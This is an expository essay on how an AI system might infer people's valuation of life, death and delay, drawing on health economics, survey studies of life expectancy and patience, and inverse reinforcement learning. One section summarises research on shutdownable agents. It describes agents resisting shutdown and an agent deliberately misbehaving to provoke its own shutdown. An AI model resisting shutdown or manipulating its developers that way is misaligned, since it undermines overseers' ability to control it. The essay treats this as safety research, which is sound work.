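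The problem still appears in new applications. *ProRL* (2026) concerns a recommender system that leads users along a path of several items. Its step rewards were positive on average, so longer paths scored higher regardless of quality. *ProRL* fixed this by subtracting the average reward from each step. This fix works for recommendations, but in a model of a human life it would make an average year worth no more than being dead. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that when failure could end an episode, agents overestimated their chances of reaching goals because the calculation left out the probability lost to failure. Correcting this made the agents survive more often and reach more goals.

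### How economists fix the level

The zero point of utility became an issue for economists when they began to model spending on health and safety. In a simple model with a constant hazard rate and no time preference, expected lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a year. Sherwin Rosen observed that the level of yearly utility then matters a great deal. In *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988), he derived the value of removing a risk at a given age from the benefits a person expects from that age onward.

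The usual formula for the utility of consumption c is c^(1−η)/(1 − η), where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For η = 2, this is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. That makes no difference when economists study saving over a fixed lifetime, because only the differences between levels matter there. If being dead is worth zero, however, the formula ranks death above any life, and a short life above a long one. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, therefore add a constant, here written ū:

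u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η).

The table uses η = 2 and an illustrative ū of 5.

| Consumption | Utility of a year without the constant | Utility of a year with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −5 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

In this model, the consumption a person would give up for an extra year equals the utility of that year divided by the marginal utility of consumption. This is 4 units at a consumption of 1 and 18 units at a consumption of 2, so doubling consumption more than quadruples the value of a year. Hall and Jones use this to explain why richer countries spend a growing share of their income on health. They project that the best share for the United States will be above 30 per cent by the middle of this century, compared with 15.4 per cent in 2000.

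Even if every year of life has positive value, a longer life can be worse when the same resources have to last longer. Suppose a person has 10 units of resources to spread over her life. Twenty-five years at 0.4 units each are worth 2.5 per year, or 62.5 in total, but thirty years at a third of a unit each are worth only 2 per year, or 60 in total. Rosen had also noticed this complication.

The constant ū also limits which gambles are worth taking. Jones models a choice about research that will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone who takes part. With the figures in the table, a person whose consumption is 1 has a utility of 4, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 5. She should therefore refuse any risk of death above one in five, however rich the research might make her. If ū were 2, her utility would be 1 and could approach 2, so she might accept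 a risk of almost one in two.

Since saving decisions don't reveal ū, the evidence has to come from choices that change how long people can expect to live. Economists look at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (Hammitt and Tunçel, 2023) asked about 1,000 US residents to value changes that would add between 7 and 28 days to their life expectancy. The answers implied about $500,000 per year of life. A system could use answers like these to set ū, but an average would hide large differences between people. If ū is 5, the model implies that anyone with consumption below 0.2 would be better off dead, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a formula fitted to richer people's choices.

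### Years worse than being dead

Health economists value a year in full health at 1 and being dead at 0. They use people's judgements to place other states of health on this scale. In the time trade-off method, a respondent who is indifferent between ten years with a condition and seven years in full health gives the condition a value of 0.7. Multiplying the number of years spent in a state of health by its value gives quality-adjusted life years.

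Under this method, a state of health can score below zero. Suppose a respondent judges eight years in a severe condition, followed by two in full health, to be exactly as good as dying at once. If v is the value of a year in that condition, then 8v + 2 = 0, so v is −0.25. A respondent who needed nine years of full health to make up for one bad year would imply a value of −9. Researchers often compress the negative values so that none is below −1, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating the average. The lower end of the scale therefore depends partly on the researchers' decisions.

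A recent working paper applies the same kind of scale to poverty. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven countries, from Nigeria and India to the United Kingdom. Their measure, θ, is the share of a year's value that a person loses by being poor:

θ = (u(not poor) − u(poor)) / (u(not poor) − u(dead)).

If being dead is worth 0 and a year out of poverty is worth 1, a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ. The researchers asked people whether they would want a drug that lengthened their lives but left their households in poverty for good, or halved their income. On this measure, somebody with 20 years left and a θ of 0.5 would need the drug to add 20 years to make up for permanent poverty, since 40 years at 0.5 are worth as much as 20 at 1. With a θ of 0.75, the drug would have to add 60 years.

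Median and mean answers give a θ between 0.5 and 1, and Decerf and colleagues use 0.75 as their main estimate. At that value, one lost year of life is as bad as 1.33 years in poverty. The results were similar across countries, age groups and levels of education, and when respondents answered for somebody else. However, the questions were hypothetical, and the results depend on dividing people into poor and not poor.

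Decerf and colleagues also assume that θ is never above 1, so a year in poverty can't be worse than being dead. They accept that some destitute people might be exceptions, but argue that governments can hardly base policies on the assumption that a poor person's death is an improvement. This is a reasonable rule for public policy, but it is a moral restriction that the survey answers don't establish.

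### Zero, a penalty or the person's own answer

Setting death at zero is harmless if the values of periods of life were measured relative to death, as in the health scales. It is a mistake if those values come from a source with an arbitrary zero, such as a reward learned from comparisons. Hibbard's rule of scoring dead people at zero has no definite meaning until we know which kind of life also scores zero.

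A designer who wants a system to protect life might choose a large penalty instead. If the function applies the penalty once, at death, and doesn't discount it, the penalty doesn't change how outcomes are ranked, because everybody dies and so every life gets the same penalty. The penalty matters if the system discounts the future, considers only a limited period, or applies the penalty for each period that the person is dead. Over a fixed horizon, subtracting 25 for every year dead gives the same ranking as adding 25 for every year alive.

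Suppose a woman has an illness that reduces the value of each of her next 40 years from 1 to 0.5. An operation would cure her, but carries a 2 per cent risk of immediate death. If being dead is worth 0, the operation has an expected value of 0.98 × 40 = 39.2, against 20 without it. A penalty of 25 for each year dead lowers the operation's value by 0.02 × 40 × 25 = 20, to 19.2, so a system that used this penalty would advise her to stay ill. It would also prolong her life if every year were worth −5 to her, because −5 is better than −25. Such penalties are sensible where ending early is always a failure. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival reward because its walking robot might otherwise try to end its episodes at the start of training.

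The better option is to use the person's own judgements about lives of different lengths. A system could ask which treatments she would accept, how much risk she would take to get rid of a symptom, and what she would give up for another year of life. It should treat her answers with care, because healthy people may misjudge what illness would be like and people's ratings change from day to day. A low rating on a bad day is therefore very weak evidence that her future years are worth less than being dead. Undervaluing her life is also the worse error, because she can later revise an estimate that is too favourable to living, but nobody can correct one that has led to her death.

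### Having no preference about length

The remaining option is not to rank lives of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose this for artificial agents, so that they don't resist being shut down. The agent should have preferences only between courses of events in which it is shut down after the same length of time. They define an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

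No single utility function can represent an agent that prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but has no preference between either of them and a long run with three. If lacking a preference meant equal utility, both short runs would have the same utility as the long one, and therefore the same as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference for two coins over one. The agent's preferences are incomplete, which means that some pairs of options have no ranking, not even a tie.

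Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. In one grid world, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. Each agent goes through many runs, which it can't tell apart, and it gets less reward for a coin if it has often chosen the same run length before. With two possible lengths, the reward can be multiplied by 0.9^(n − m/2), where m is the number of earlier runs and n is how many of them had the chosen length. After one long run, the multiplier is about 0.95 for another long run and about 1.05 for a short one. The best plan is to press the button half the time and collect as much as possible either way. The agents learned to do roughly this, and they needed only a little more training than ordinary agents to become good at collecting coins.

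In real environments, agents are uncertain when they will be shut down. Thornley and colleagues argue that, under some further conditions, their agents would never give anything up to make shutdown more likely at one time than another, and so would not resist it. They reject Martin and colleagues' earlier suggestion of making agents want to be shut down, because such an agent might misbehave on purpose to get its developers to stop it.

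The proposal fails as a model of people's preferences about their own lives. A system that was neutral about the length of a woman's life would not spend any of her money on a medicine that only gave her more years. People do pay for extra years, and Hammitt and Tunçel's respondents offered more money for larger gains in life expectancy. An assistant could still be neutral about how long it runs while ranking lives of different lengths for the person it serves.

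A partial ranking may suit some people. A woman may be unable to choose between ten years of work she loves and fifteen quieter years. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to either life, such as an extra week of holiday, would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she may have no ranking of the two lives, and a system that gave each a number would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. The system could instead rank only the pairs she ranks and ask her about the others when they arise.

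### The lifespan dilemma

If each year of life has a positive value and death is worth zero, the chance of a long enough life can justify almost any risk of death. *Lifespan Dilemma* (steven0461 and Yudkowsky) describes a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised from an argument by Wei Dai. In the first option, a person will probably live for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros. In the second, she will almost certainly die, but has one chance in 10^1000 of living unimaginably longer. Most people would take the first option, however long the possible life in the second.

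A series of small trades can nevertheless lead her from the first option to the second. Suppose each trade lowers her chance of survival by one part in a million and makes the promised life ten times longer. If value is proportional to length, every trade multiplies her expected utility by almost ten, so she should accept. After about 2.3 billion trades, her chance of survival has fallen by a factor of 10^1000.

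Making extra years count for less doesn't stop the trades if the total can still grow without limit. With the square root in the example of Bommier's model, each trade just needs a larger increase in length of life. Hall and Jones's formula limits the utility of a single year, but not the number of years. According to steven0461 and Yudkowsky, avoiding the second option seems to require either a utility function with an upper limit or a rule other than expected utility.

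One function with an upper limit gives a life of T years the value T/(T + 100). A life of 900 years is worth 0.9, and no life is worth more than 1, so somebody who expected 900 years would refuse any trade with a risk of death above 10 per cent. Once she expected about 100 million years, she would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk, and the series of trades would end. The drawback is that very long lives become nearly equal in value. Extending a life from 9,900 years to 19,900 adds only 0.005, which may seem far too little to someone who expects to enjoy the second ten thousand years as much as the first.

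Evidence from ordinary lifespans doesn't settle which curve is right. Hammitt and Tunçel report an earlier survey in which more than 1,400 Americans aged 40 to 60 chose between living to 80 for certain and an even chance of living to 70 or 90. About 38 per cent preferred certainty, 35 per cent preferred the gamble and the rest were indifferent. When the gamble was between 65 and 95, 59 per cent preferred certainty. In another study, 150 respondents faced cancer treatment choices, and 77 per cent preferred a gamble with a small chance of long survival to surviving for the gamble's average of 18 or 24 months. A system could fit a different curve to each of these people, but for lives of thousands of years its advice would depend on the formula its designer picked.

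## What studies of life expectancy and patience have found

If the risk of dying makes people favour the present, as the hazard-rate models imply, people who expect to live longer should be more patient. Researchers long tested this by comparing people of different ages. Some found that patience rises with age, some that it falls and some that it stays the same. Age is a poor substitute for life expectancy, because older people have also had more time to learn, earn and save.

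### Remaining years and patience in 76 countries

Sunde, Falk and Hermle, in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, separated the two with survey data from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each respondent made five choices between 100 euros today and a larger sum in 12 months, and each answer determined the next sum on offer. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to give something up today to benefit more later. The researchers combined the answers into a patience score, giving the money choices about 71 per cent of the weight.

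The life expectancy data came from United Nations tables of the average number of years left to people of each age and sex in each country. Patient people may smoke less and study longer, and so live longer. Using averages limits this reverse effect of patience on life expectancy, because a respondent's own habits hardly change them.

Their statistical model is

patience = γ × remaining years + age effect + sex effect + country effect + other traits + error.

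The age effect absorbs whatever people of the same age share across countries, and the country effect absorbs whatever residents of the same country share. The model estimates γ from the remaining variation. Suppose that in one country 20-year-olds can expect 60 more years and 50-year-olds 32, while in another the figures are 45 and 25. Between those ages, people lose 28 expected years in the first country and 20 in the second. If having more years left makes people more patient, patience should fall more, or rise less, between 20 and 50 in the first country.

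Sunde and colleagues found that ten more years of remaining life expectancy was associated with patience 0.163 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.09 to 0.23). If patience follows a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the distribution and about the 56th percentile. The estimate barely changed when they accounted for education, income, religion and language. Remaining life expectancy had a weaker association with returning favours and no significant association with risk-taking, altruism or trust.

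The results also help explain the conflicting findings about age. Patience fell steadily with age when the model left out life expectancy, but rose until about 60 and then levelled off when the model included it. The apparent decline with age may therefore have come from having fewer years left to live.

Patience generally fell as life expectancy fell, but groups with very few years left were more patient than groups with slightly more. Sunde and colleagues suspected that patient people were more likely to survive long enough to be in these groups. They tested this with a simulation in which each lost year of life expectancy lowered patience by the amount they had estimated, but more patient people had a lower risk of dying. Simulated patience began to rise at about the same point as in the real data.

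Selective survival of this kind hides part of the link in their data because it makes groups close to death look more patient. It would instead create a link in a study that compared each person's patience with how long they lived, even if life expectancy had no effect on anyone's patience.

The survey covers one point in time, so something else that varies with both age and country could explain the association. The estimate stayed about the same when Sunde and colleagues accounted for several such factors, including the national income, democracy and political violence that each generation had lived through. They still describe it as a correlation, because they did not follow people over time to see whether their patience changed with their life expectancy.

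### Survival chances around Durban

National averages may differ from what people believe about their own lives. Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009), in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, asked 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, how sure they were of being alive in a year. AIDS was killing many young adults there, so age predicted a person's risk of death less well than it does in richer countries. Respondents also made nine hypothetical choices, such as between 54 rand today and 80 rand in 30 days.

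Age had no significant relationship with discounting, but expected survival did:

| Stated chance of living another year | Respondents | Median discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 36 | 4.3% |
| 70–80% | 48 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 24 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.3% |

The first three rows fit the theory, but the last does not. People who were certain of surviving were as impatient, by this measure, as those who gave themselves the lowest chance. This U-shaped pattern remained when Chao and colleagues accounted for health, education and other differences, with the lowest discounting at a survival chance of about 80 per cent. They could not explain why the most confident group was so impatient. Some of those 67 people may have said "100 per cent" out of optimism or faith rather than as an estimate, but this can't be tested with the data.

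Physical health showed a similar, weaker pattern. Chao and colleagues suggest that very ill people may need cash at once for medical care, while healthy people may want to enjoy their money while they still can. The sample was small, most respondents ran or had run small businesses, and the researchers had no good measure of household income.

### When life expectancy changes

Stronger evidence comes from cases where something outside people's control changed how long they could expect to live. Malawi began providing free antiretroviral therapy, the drug treatment for HIV, in 2004. The therapy reached clinics in three rural areas covered by a long-running survey shortly before the survey's 2008 round. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, Baranov and Kohler compared people living near those clinics with those further away, before and after treatment arrived.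 Even a few extra kilometres made treatment harder to get, because patients had to return often and few people had a car or motorcycle.

In 2006, savings did not vary with distance from the clinics. By 2010, living about 6 kilometres closer had raised the likelihood of having any savings by 10 percentage points, from a starting level of about 20 per cent across the sample. Living closer also raised spending on education by about $2.50 per child over three months, and children's schooling by 0.3 years. Baranov and Kohler calculate that the same difference in distance added about six years to people's own estimates of their life expectancy.

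The effect on savings was at least as large among people who had tested negative for HIV. They did not need the drugs, but a future infection had become less likely to kill them. The increase in education spending was about 30 per cent smaller in this group and no longer statistically significant. Neither reported earnings nor spending on children's clothes rose near the clinics, so a general increase in income is an unlikely explanation.

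Baranov and Kohler could not rule out that less worry about AIDS improved people's mental health and made them more productive. They also had no savings data from before 2006, so they estimated earlier savings from people's other characteristics. They found no sign that savings were already growing faster near the clinics, but this is a weaker check than real records.

A child of a parent with Huntington disease, a fatal brain disorder, has an even chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people who had started with this same risk but differed in whether they turned out to have the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so a 10 per cent shorter life expectancy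 went with about 10 per cent lower college attendance. Family background is unlikely to explain the difference because children inherit the mutation by chance, but early symptoms could have interfered with study directly.

Neither study measured patience itself. Suppose a course costs as much as ten years of the extra pay it brings. Someone with 40 working years ahead gains 30 years of extra pay, while someone with eight loses the equivalent of two. The second person should skip the course even if she cares about her later years exactly as much as the present (δ = 1). Saving is even harder to interpret, because a longer life may give people a reason to save more, if it means more years of old age to pay for, or less, if it means more years of work.

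### Thinking about death

Psychologists have tried to study the question in the laboratory by reminding people that they will die. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) had 118 participants think about their own death or dental pain, then choose between $50 now and larger sums in three months. People who had thought about death wanted $66.67 to wait, compared with $72.84 for those who had thought about dental pain, so the reminder seemed to make them more patient.

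Later experiments do not support this result. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports a preregistered repeat (the researchers published their plan in advance) that found no effect on discount rates. It did reproduce an earlier finding about imagining future events, so its methods could detect a change in discounting when there was one.

Two other experiments found the opposite, that thinking about death increased discounting. Sonmez (2021), in *The effect of COVID-19-induced mortality salience on delay discounting*, tested the idea during the pandemic, when the danger was real. According to *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, participants in this study who thought about death wanted 342.35 in three months in place of 200 now, and discounted more than the control group. Yanagisawa, Kashima and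 colleagues (2021), in *Neural Representations of Death in the Cortical Midline Structures Promote Temporal Discounting*, found that people in a brain scanner discounted more when they thought about their own future death than when they thought about other things.

These experiments found effects in both directions, and one clearly found no effect, so there is little reason to expect a reminder of death to have any particular effect. They are also a poor test of the hazard-rate models, because writing about death for a few minutes doesn't make people more likely to die and may not change their estimate of when they will.

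### Danger that people cannot control

Poor people tend to save less, take less care of their health and have children earlier than better-off people. In *The Behavioural Constellation of Deprivation* (2017), Gillian Pepper and Daniel Nettle argue that this can be a reasonable response to having little control over the future, especially over risks of death that people cannot reduce by their own efforts.

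In this example with invented numbers, two women are deciding whether to quit smoking. If nothing else could kill them, quitting would raise their chance of reaching 70 from 0.7 to 0.9. The first woman lives in a safe place and has a 0.9 chance of surviving all other dangers until 70, so quitting adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to her chance of reaching that age. The second woman's chance of surviving other dangers is only 0.5, so quitting adds 0.10. If quitting takes the same effort for both, it may be reasonable for the first to quit and the second to keep smoking. Their chances of reaching 70 are then 0.81 and 0.35, a wider gap than the other dangers alone would have produced.

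Poverty may explain some of the association between life expectancy and patience, since somebody who can't pay this week's rent may take a smaller, earlier sum however long she expects to live. It does not seem to explain the whole association, because Sunde and colleagues' estimate held when they controlled for income. But their life tables combine avoidable and unavoidable deaths, so the estimate doesn't show that the association comes from dangers people can't control.

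Experiments have cast doubt on a related theory, life history theory. Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported in 2011 that reminders of mortality affected Americans' patience and risk-taking differently depending on how well off their families had been in childhood. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* describes three failed attempts to find this pattern in British participants, though cultural differences might explain the failures. Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker later ran a preregistered replication and, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk taking*, concluded that their results challenge the theory's usefulness for explaining differences between individuals. This counts against the claim that a brief reminder of mortality brings out the effects of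 a poor childhood, but it is much weaker evidence against Pepper and Nettle, whose argument concerns people who live with danger for years.

### Policies that pay off after a lifetime

If people discount the future because they expect to die, they should value a benefit much less if it arrives after their death, unless they care about what happens then. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, looked for such a drop in a survey of 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between pairs of invented policies that differed in cost, policy area, the number of British lives saved and when the benefits would arrive. Some respondents saw the delay in years, while others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

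People preferred earlier benefits. A policy that paid off shortly after the respondent's lifetime was 8 percentage points less likely to win than one that paid off within it, and a policy that paid off long afterwards was 14 points less likely. The answers to delays in years show whether the end of life made a special difference:

| Age of respondents | Delays on either side of their likely death | Fall in support between them | Fall in support from 65 to 100 years |
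|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 and 65 years | 4 points | 12 points |
| 35–54 | 30 and 50 years | 7 points | 10 points |
| 55 and over | 10 and 30 years | 10 points | 8 points |

The intervals have different lengths, so the fall per decade is a fairer comparison. The youngest group's support fell by 2.7 points per decade around the likely time of death and by 3.4 points per decade between 65 and 100 years. The middle group's support fell by 3.5 and 2.9 points per decade, respectively. The oldest group's support fell faster around the end of life, by 5 points per decade, but it fell almost as fast between 30 and 50 years, when most of them would already be dead.

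The pattern was much the same for parents and people without children, and it changed little when Barnfield used respondents' own estimates of how long they would live. The number of lives saved mattered more than timing. People much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives long after their death to one that would save 500 within their lifetime.

For benefits like these, the after-death weight b therefore seems to be close to 1. The continued fall between 65 and 100 years must have a cause other than the respondent's own death, and Barnfield suggests that the cause is doubt about whether governments will keep such distant promises. The policies were hypothetical and described only in outline. The result also may not extend to benefits that respondents would have received themselves, because a person can care about strangers' lives in 2100 without caring about a payment that arrives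 after her own death.

### What the choices measure

The risk of dying before a payment arrives is too small to explain most of the impatience in these surveys. Sunde and colleagues asked about a delay of 12 months. If a respondent's risk of dying within the year falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected value of 100 euros due in a year rises by only about 50 cents. In Durban, the median respondent discounted by about 2 per cent a day, which makes 80 rand in 30 days worth about 44 rand now. If the risk of dying were the only reason for this discounting, that respondent would have to put their chance of surviving a year below one in a thousand. The average respondent put it at 82 per cent.

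People's beliefs about their survival can differ greatly from the official tables, though. Baranov and Kohler's respondents put their risk of dying within five years at 39 per cent, while life tables for people aged 35 to 40 gave 10 per cent. These figures imply annual risks of about 9 and 2 per cent. A system that took the survival probability s from the tables would mistake this overestimate of risk for a low δ.

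Life expectancy and patience could also be linked for reasons unrelated to living to collect a particular payment. People who expect long lives may get into the habit of planning ahead. They may also live in places where they need cash less urgently or have more reason to trust that a promised payment will come. All of these would produce similar answers to a question about 100 euros. To tell them apart, a system would have to ask people how likely they think they are to be alive when the payment is due, what they need the money for today, whether they expect the payment to arrive and who would receive it if they died.

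## Whether impatience under high mortality is a value or a by-product

Suppose an AI system manages money for four women. Each values £150 in a year at £90 today, so each takes £100 now instead. The table gives each woman's reasons in the terms of the £150 formula and shows what the later payment would be worth to her if a treatment made her survival certain.

| | δ | s | b | Worth of the £150 today | Worth if survival were certain |
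|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 1 | any | £90 | £90 |
| Bella | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | £90 | £150 |
| Carla | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | £90 | £112.50 |
| Dora | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | £90 | £150 |

Once the danger is gone, everyone except Anna waits. A system that had learned only "prefers money now" would keep taking the £100 for all four. By their own valuations, this would cost Bella and Dora £50 each and Carla £12.50. A system that attributed all impatience to danger would make Anna wait, which would cost her £10.

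The error grows with the delay. At a yearly factor of 0.6, £1 in ten years is worth about 0.6p today, so the system would want at least about £165 then to give up £1 now. If they were out of danger, Carla would ask for about £18 and Bella for £1. A pension plan based on the wrong reading would save almost nothing for Bella.

Watching more choices of the same kind distinguishes only Dora from the others. If the yearly risks stay constant, Anna, Bella and Carla all give a payment two years away a weight of 0.36. Dora gives it 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, because the part of its value that depends on her heirs does not shrink as her chance of survival falls.

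### What behaviour leaves open

Inferring a person's discount factor is easiest when the observer knows everything else about her. In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi assume that the observer knows the rewards, the probability of every outcome and the person's complete plan. Even then, her behaviour only narrows the discount factor, γ, to a range. For example, if she can have either a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and a reward of 1 in every later period, the options are worth 1 and γ/(1 − γ). Her choice shows only whether γ is above or below a half.

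In a larger example, with four situations and two possible actions in each, one plan is best for every factor below 0.38, another for factors between 0.38 and 0.91, and another above 0.91. Suppose a woman who places no value on money after her death follows the plan for the middle range. Her factor is then δ × s. If the observer knows that s is 0.8, δ could be anything from about 0.48 (0.38 / 0.8) upwards, so she may have no time preference at all. Allowing for small mistakes widens the range further. For example, the plan that is best only above 0.91 is within 0.1 of the best for every factor from 0.09 upwards.

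Usually the observer doesn't know the rewards either, and has to assume a discount factor to infer them. Suppose Bella, whose combined factor is 0.6, could spend a year on the coast. The observer might credit her with a pleasure of 600 on arriving and a pain of 1,000 on leaving a year later. At a factor of 0.6 these cancel (600 − 0.6 × 1,000 = 0), so they wouldn't affect what she does, and the observer can't rule them out from her behaviour. At a factor of 0.59 they add a spurious 10 to the value of going. At a factor of 1, which is Bella's once she is safe, they subtract 400.

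Her behaviour doesn't limit the size of such imaginary pleasures and pains, so a tiny error about discounting can outweigh everything she really cares about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove this for the standard models of choice. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans in the same order. No learner that uses these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large, however small the error in the discount factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

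The same result holds for errors about the odds, including the odds of survival. Suppose a woman's choices show that she values a treatment at 8, and the learner believes that 80 per cent of patients survive it. She might value surviving at 10 and dying at 0, or surviving at 0 and dying at 40, because 0.8 × 10 and 0.2 × 40 are both 8. If the true survival rate is 90 per cent, the treatment is worth 9 on the first, sensible reading and 4 on the second, perverse one.

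These theorems concern the worst case, and no sensible designer would let a system take the perverse reading seriously. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions could avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still included. They also point out that misjudging β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the best option, does not cause this problem. Better models of people also help in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

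A cure creates a further difficulty because it changes the discount itself. Skalse and Abate showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that even with unlimited data and a correct model of how a person discounts, her rewards remain too ambiguous to determine what would be best under a different discount. The result holds in almost every environment where behaviour has a limited horizon, provided the old and new discounts treat the next step differently. An AI would face this problem if it used rewards learned before Bella's treatment to plan for her afterwards.

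A designer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the survival probability separate from δ, so that a cure changes only the survival probability. The system then needs the survival probability she believed she had while it was observing her.

### Values and mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how a person turns her values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that leads from the rewards to her behaviour, including her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to match. Bella may be a good planner who dislikes waiting, a patient woman who exaggerates her risk of dying, or someone who takes the first offer regardless of what she values.

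Picking the simplest pair of reward function and planning method doesn't help, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person values nothing and acts from fixed habit. A realistic account takes longer to state because it has to list human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system acting on an inferred reward function cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. Watching the person in more situations would help if she were known to plan perfectly, but not necessarily otherwise.

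Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a system needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. The comparison of the four women relies on one. If Bella starts to wait after her treatment, we conclude that she never minded waiting. This assumes that she believed the good news and acted on it sensibly. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational.

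Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built assumptions of this kind into an algorithm. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be for each of many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how often they act at random and whether they foresee their own changes of mind.

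In their example, a diner walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She could have reached another branch of the same shop sooner, so she probably didn't set out for doughnuts. The algorithm infers that she preferred the café but gave in to temptation when she got close. Another diner reaches the café by a longer route that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing that it was closed. When a diner ate doughnuts on two of three outings, the algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that she liked the café better. A version that didn't allow for changes of mind inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

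Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the first two walks. The explanations they rated highest were giving in to temptation and avoiding it, which agrees with the algorithm's results. A patient who overestimates her risk of dying resembles the diner looking for noodles, and an algorithm that allows for false beliefs could detect this. With only a few observations, the algorithm often returns several explanations, as the human judges did.

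However, the algorithm assumes from the start that impatience is not a value. It treats hyperbolic discounting as a departure from good planning, and identifies what a person wants with her undiscounted utilities. It therefore never counts the diner's stronger desire for doughnuts when they are close as one of her values, regardless of what she would say about it.

### Choices close to ruin

Danger also changes which risks people take. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study artificial agents with a budget that grows or shrinks with each reward. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero. It aims only to maximize expected total reward, so it has no built-in preference for or against risk.

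One of their agents is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's patience. It can ask the user for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. When the budget is large, the assistant gives the moderate answer.

Now suppose the budget is 10 and only one round remains. The assistant cannot lose more than the 10 it has, so the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the very detailed one is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It therefore gives the very detailed answer. With the same budget and many rounds ahead, it asks for more detail, because if it ran out it would lose all the later rewards. An observer who didn't know about the budget would think the assistant reckless, timid or sensible depending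 on the case, though its rewards are the same each time.

The same reasoning applies to people. If a dying woman spends her savings on an unproven treatment, she may have no general taste for gambling, and a system should not buy her risky shares after she recovers. The assistant also ignores any part of a loss beyond its budget, as a woman with b = 0 would ignore losses that fall on her heirs. Raising the penalty for a bad outcome doesn't deter the assistant, because its budget limits what it can lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer must instead reward actions that can't lead to that outcome, if any exist.

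Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried a similar problem on five language models. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and a player who runs out of money has to stop. Starting with the golden coin gives an expected final sum of $6.88, against $6.50 for the silver one. The three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when they had room to think and silver when told to think as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not a statistical result, but it gives another reason not to infer an attitude to risk from a single choice.

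### Questions that tell the four women apart

Three valuations would identify the women's reasons, if they could answer accurately. A system could ask each of them what £150 in a year is worth to her today in three cases: if the money goes to her heirs should she die (V), if the promise lapses at her death (L), and if she were certain to survive (C). From the formula,

δ = C/150, s = L/C and b = (V − L)/(C − L).

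Dora's answers are £90, £75 and £150, which give δ = 1, s = 0.5 and b = 15/75 = 0.2. Anna answers £90 every time. For her, C − L is zero and b has no solution, because someone who is sure to survive reveals nothing about how she values money that arrives after her death.

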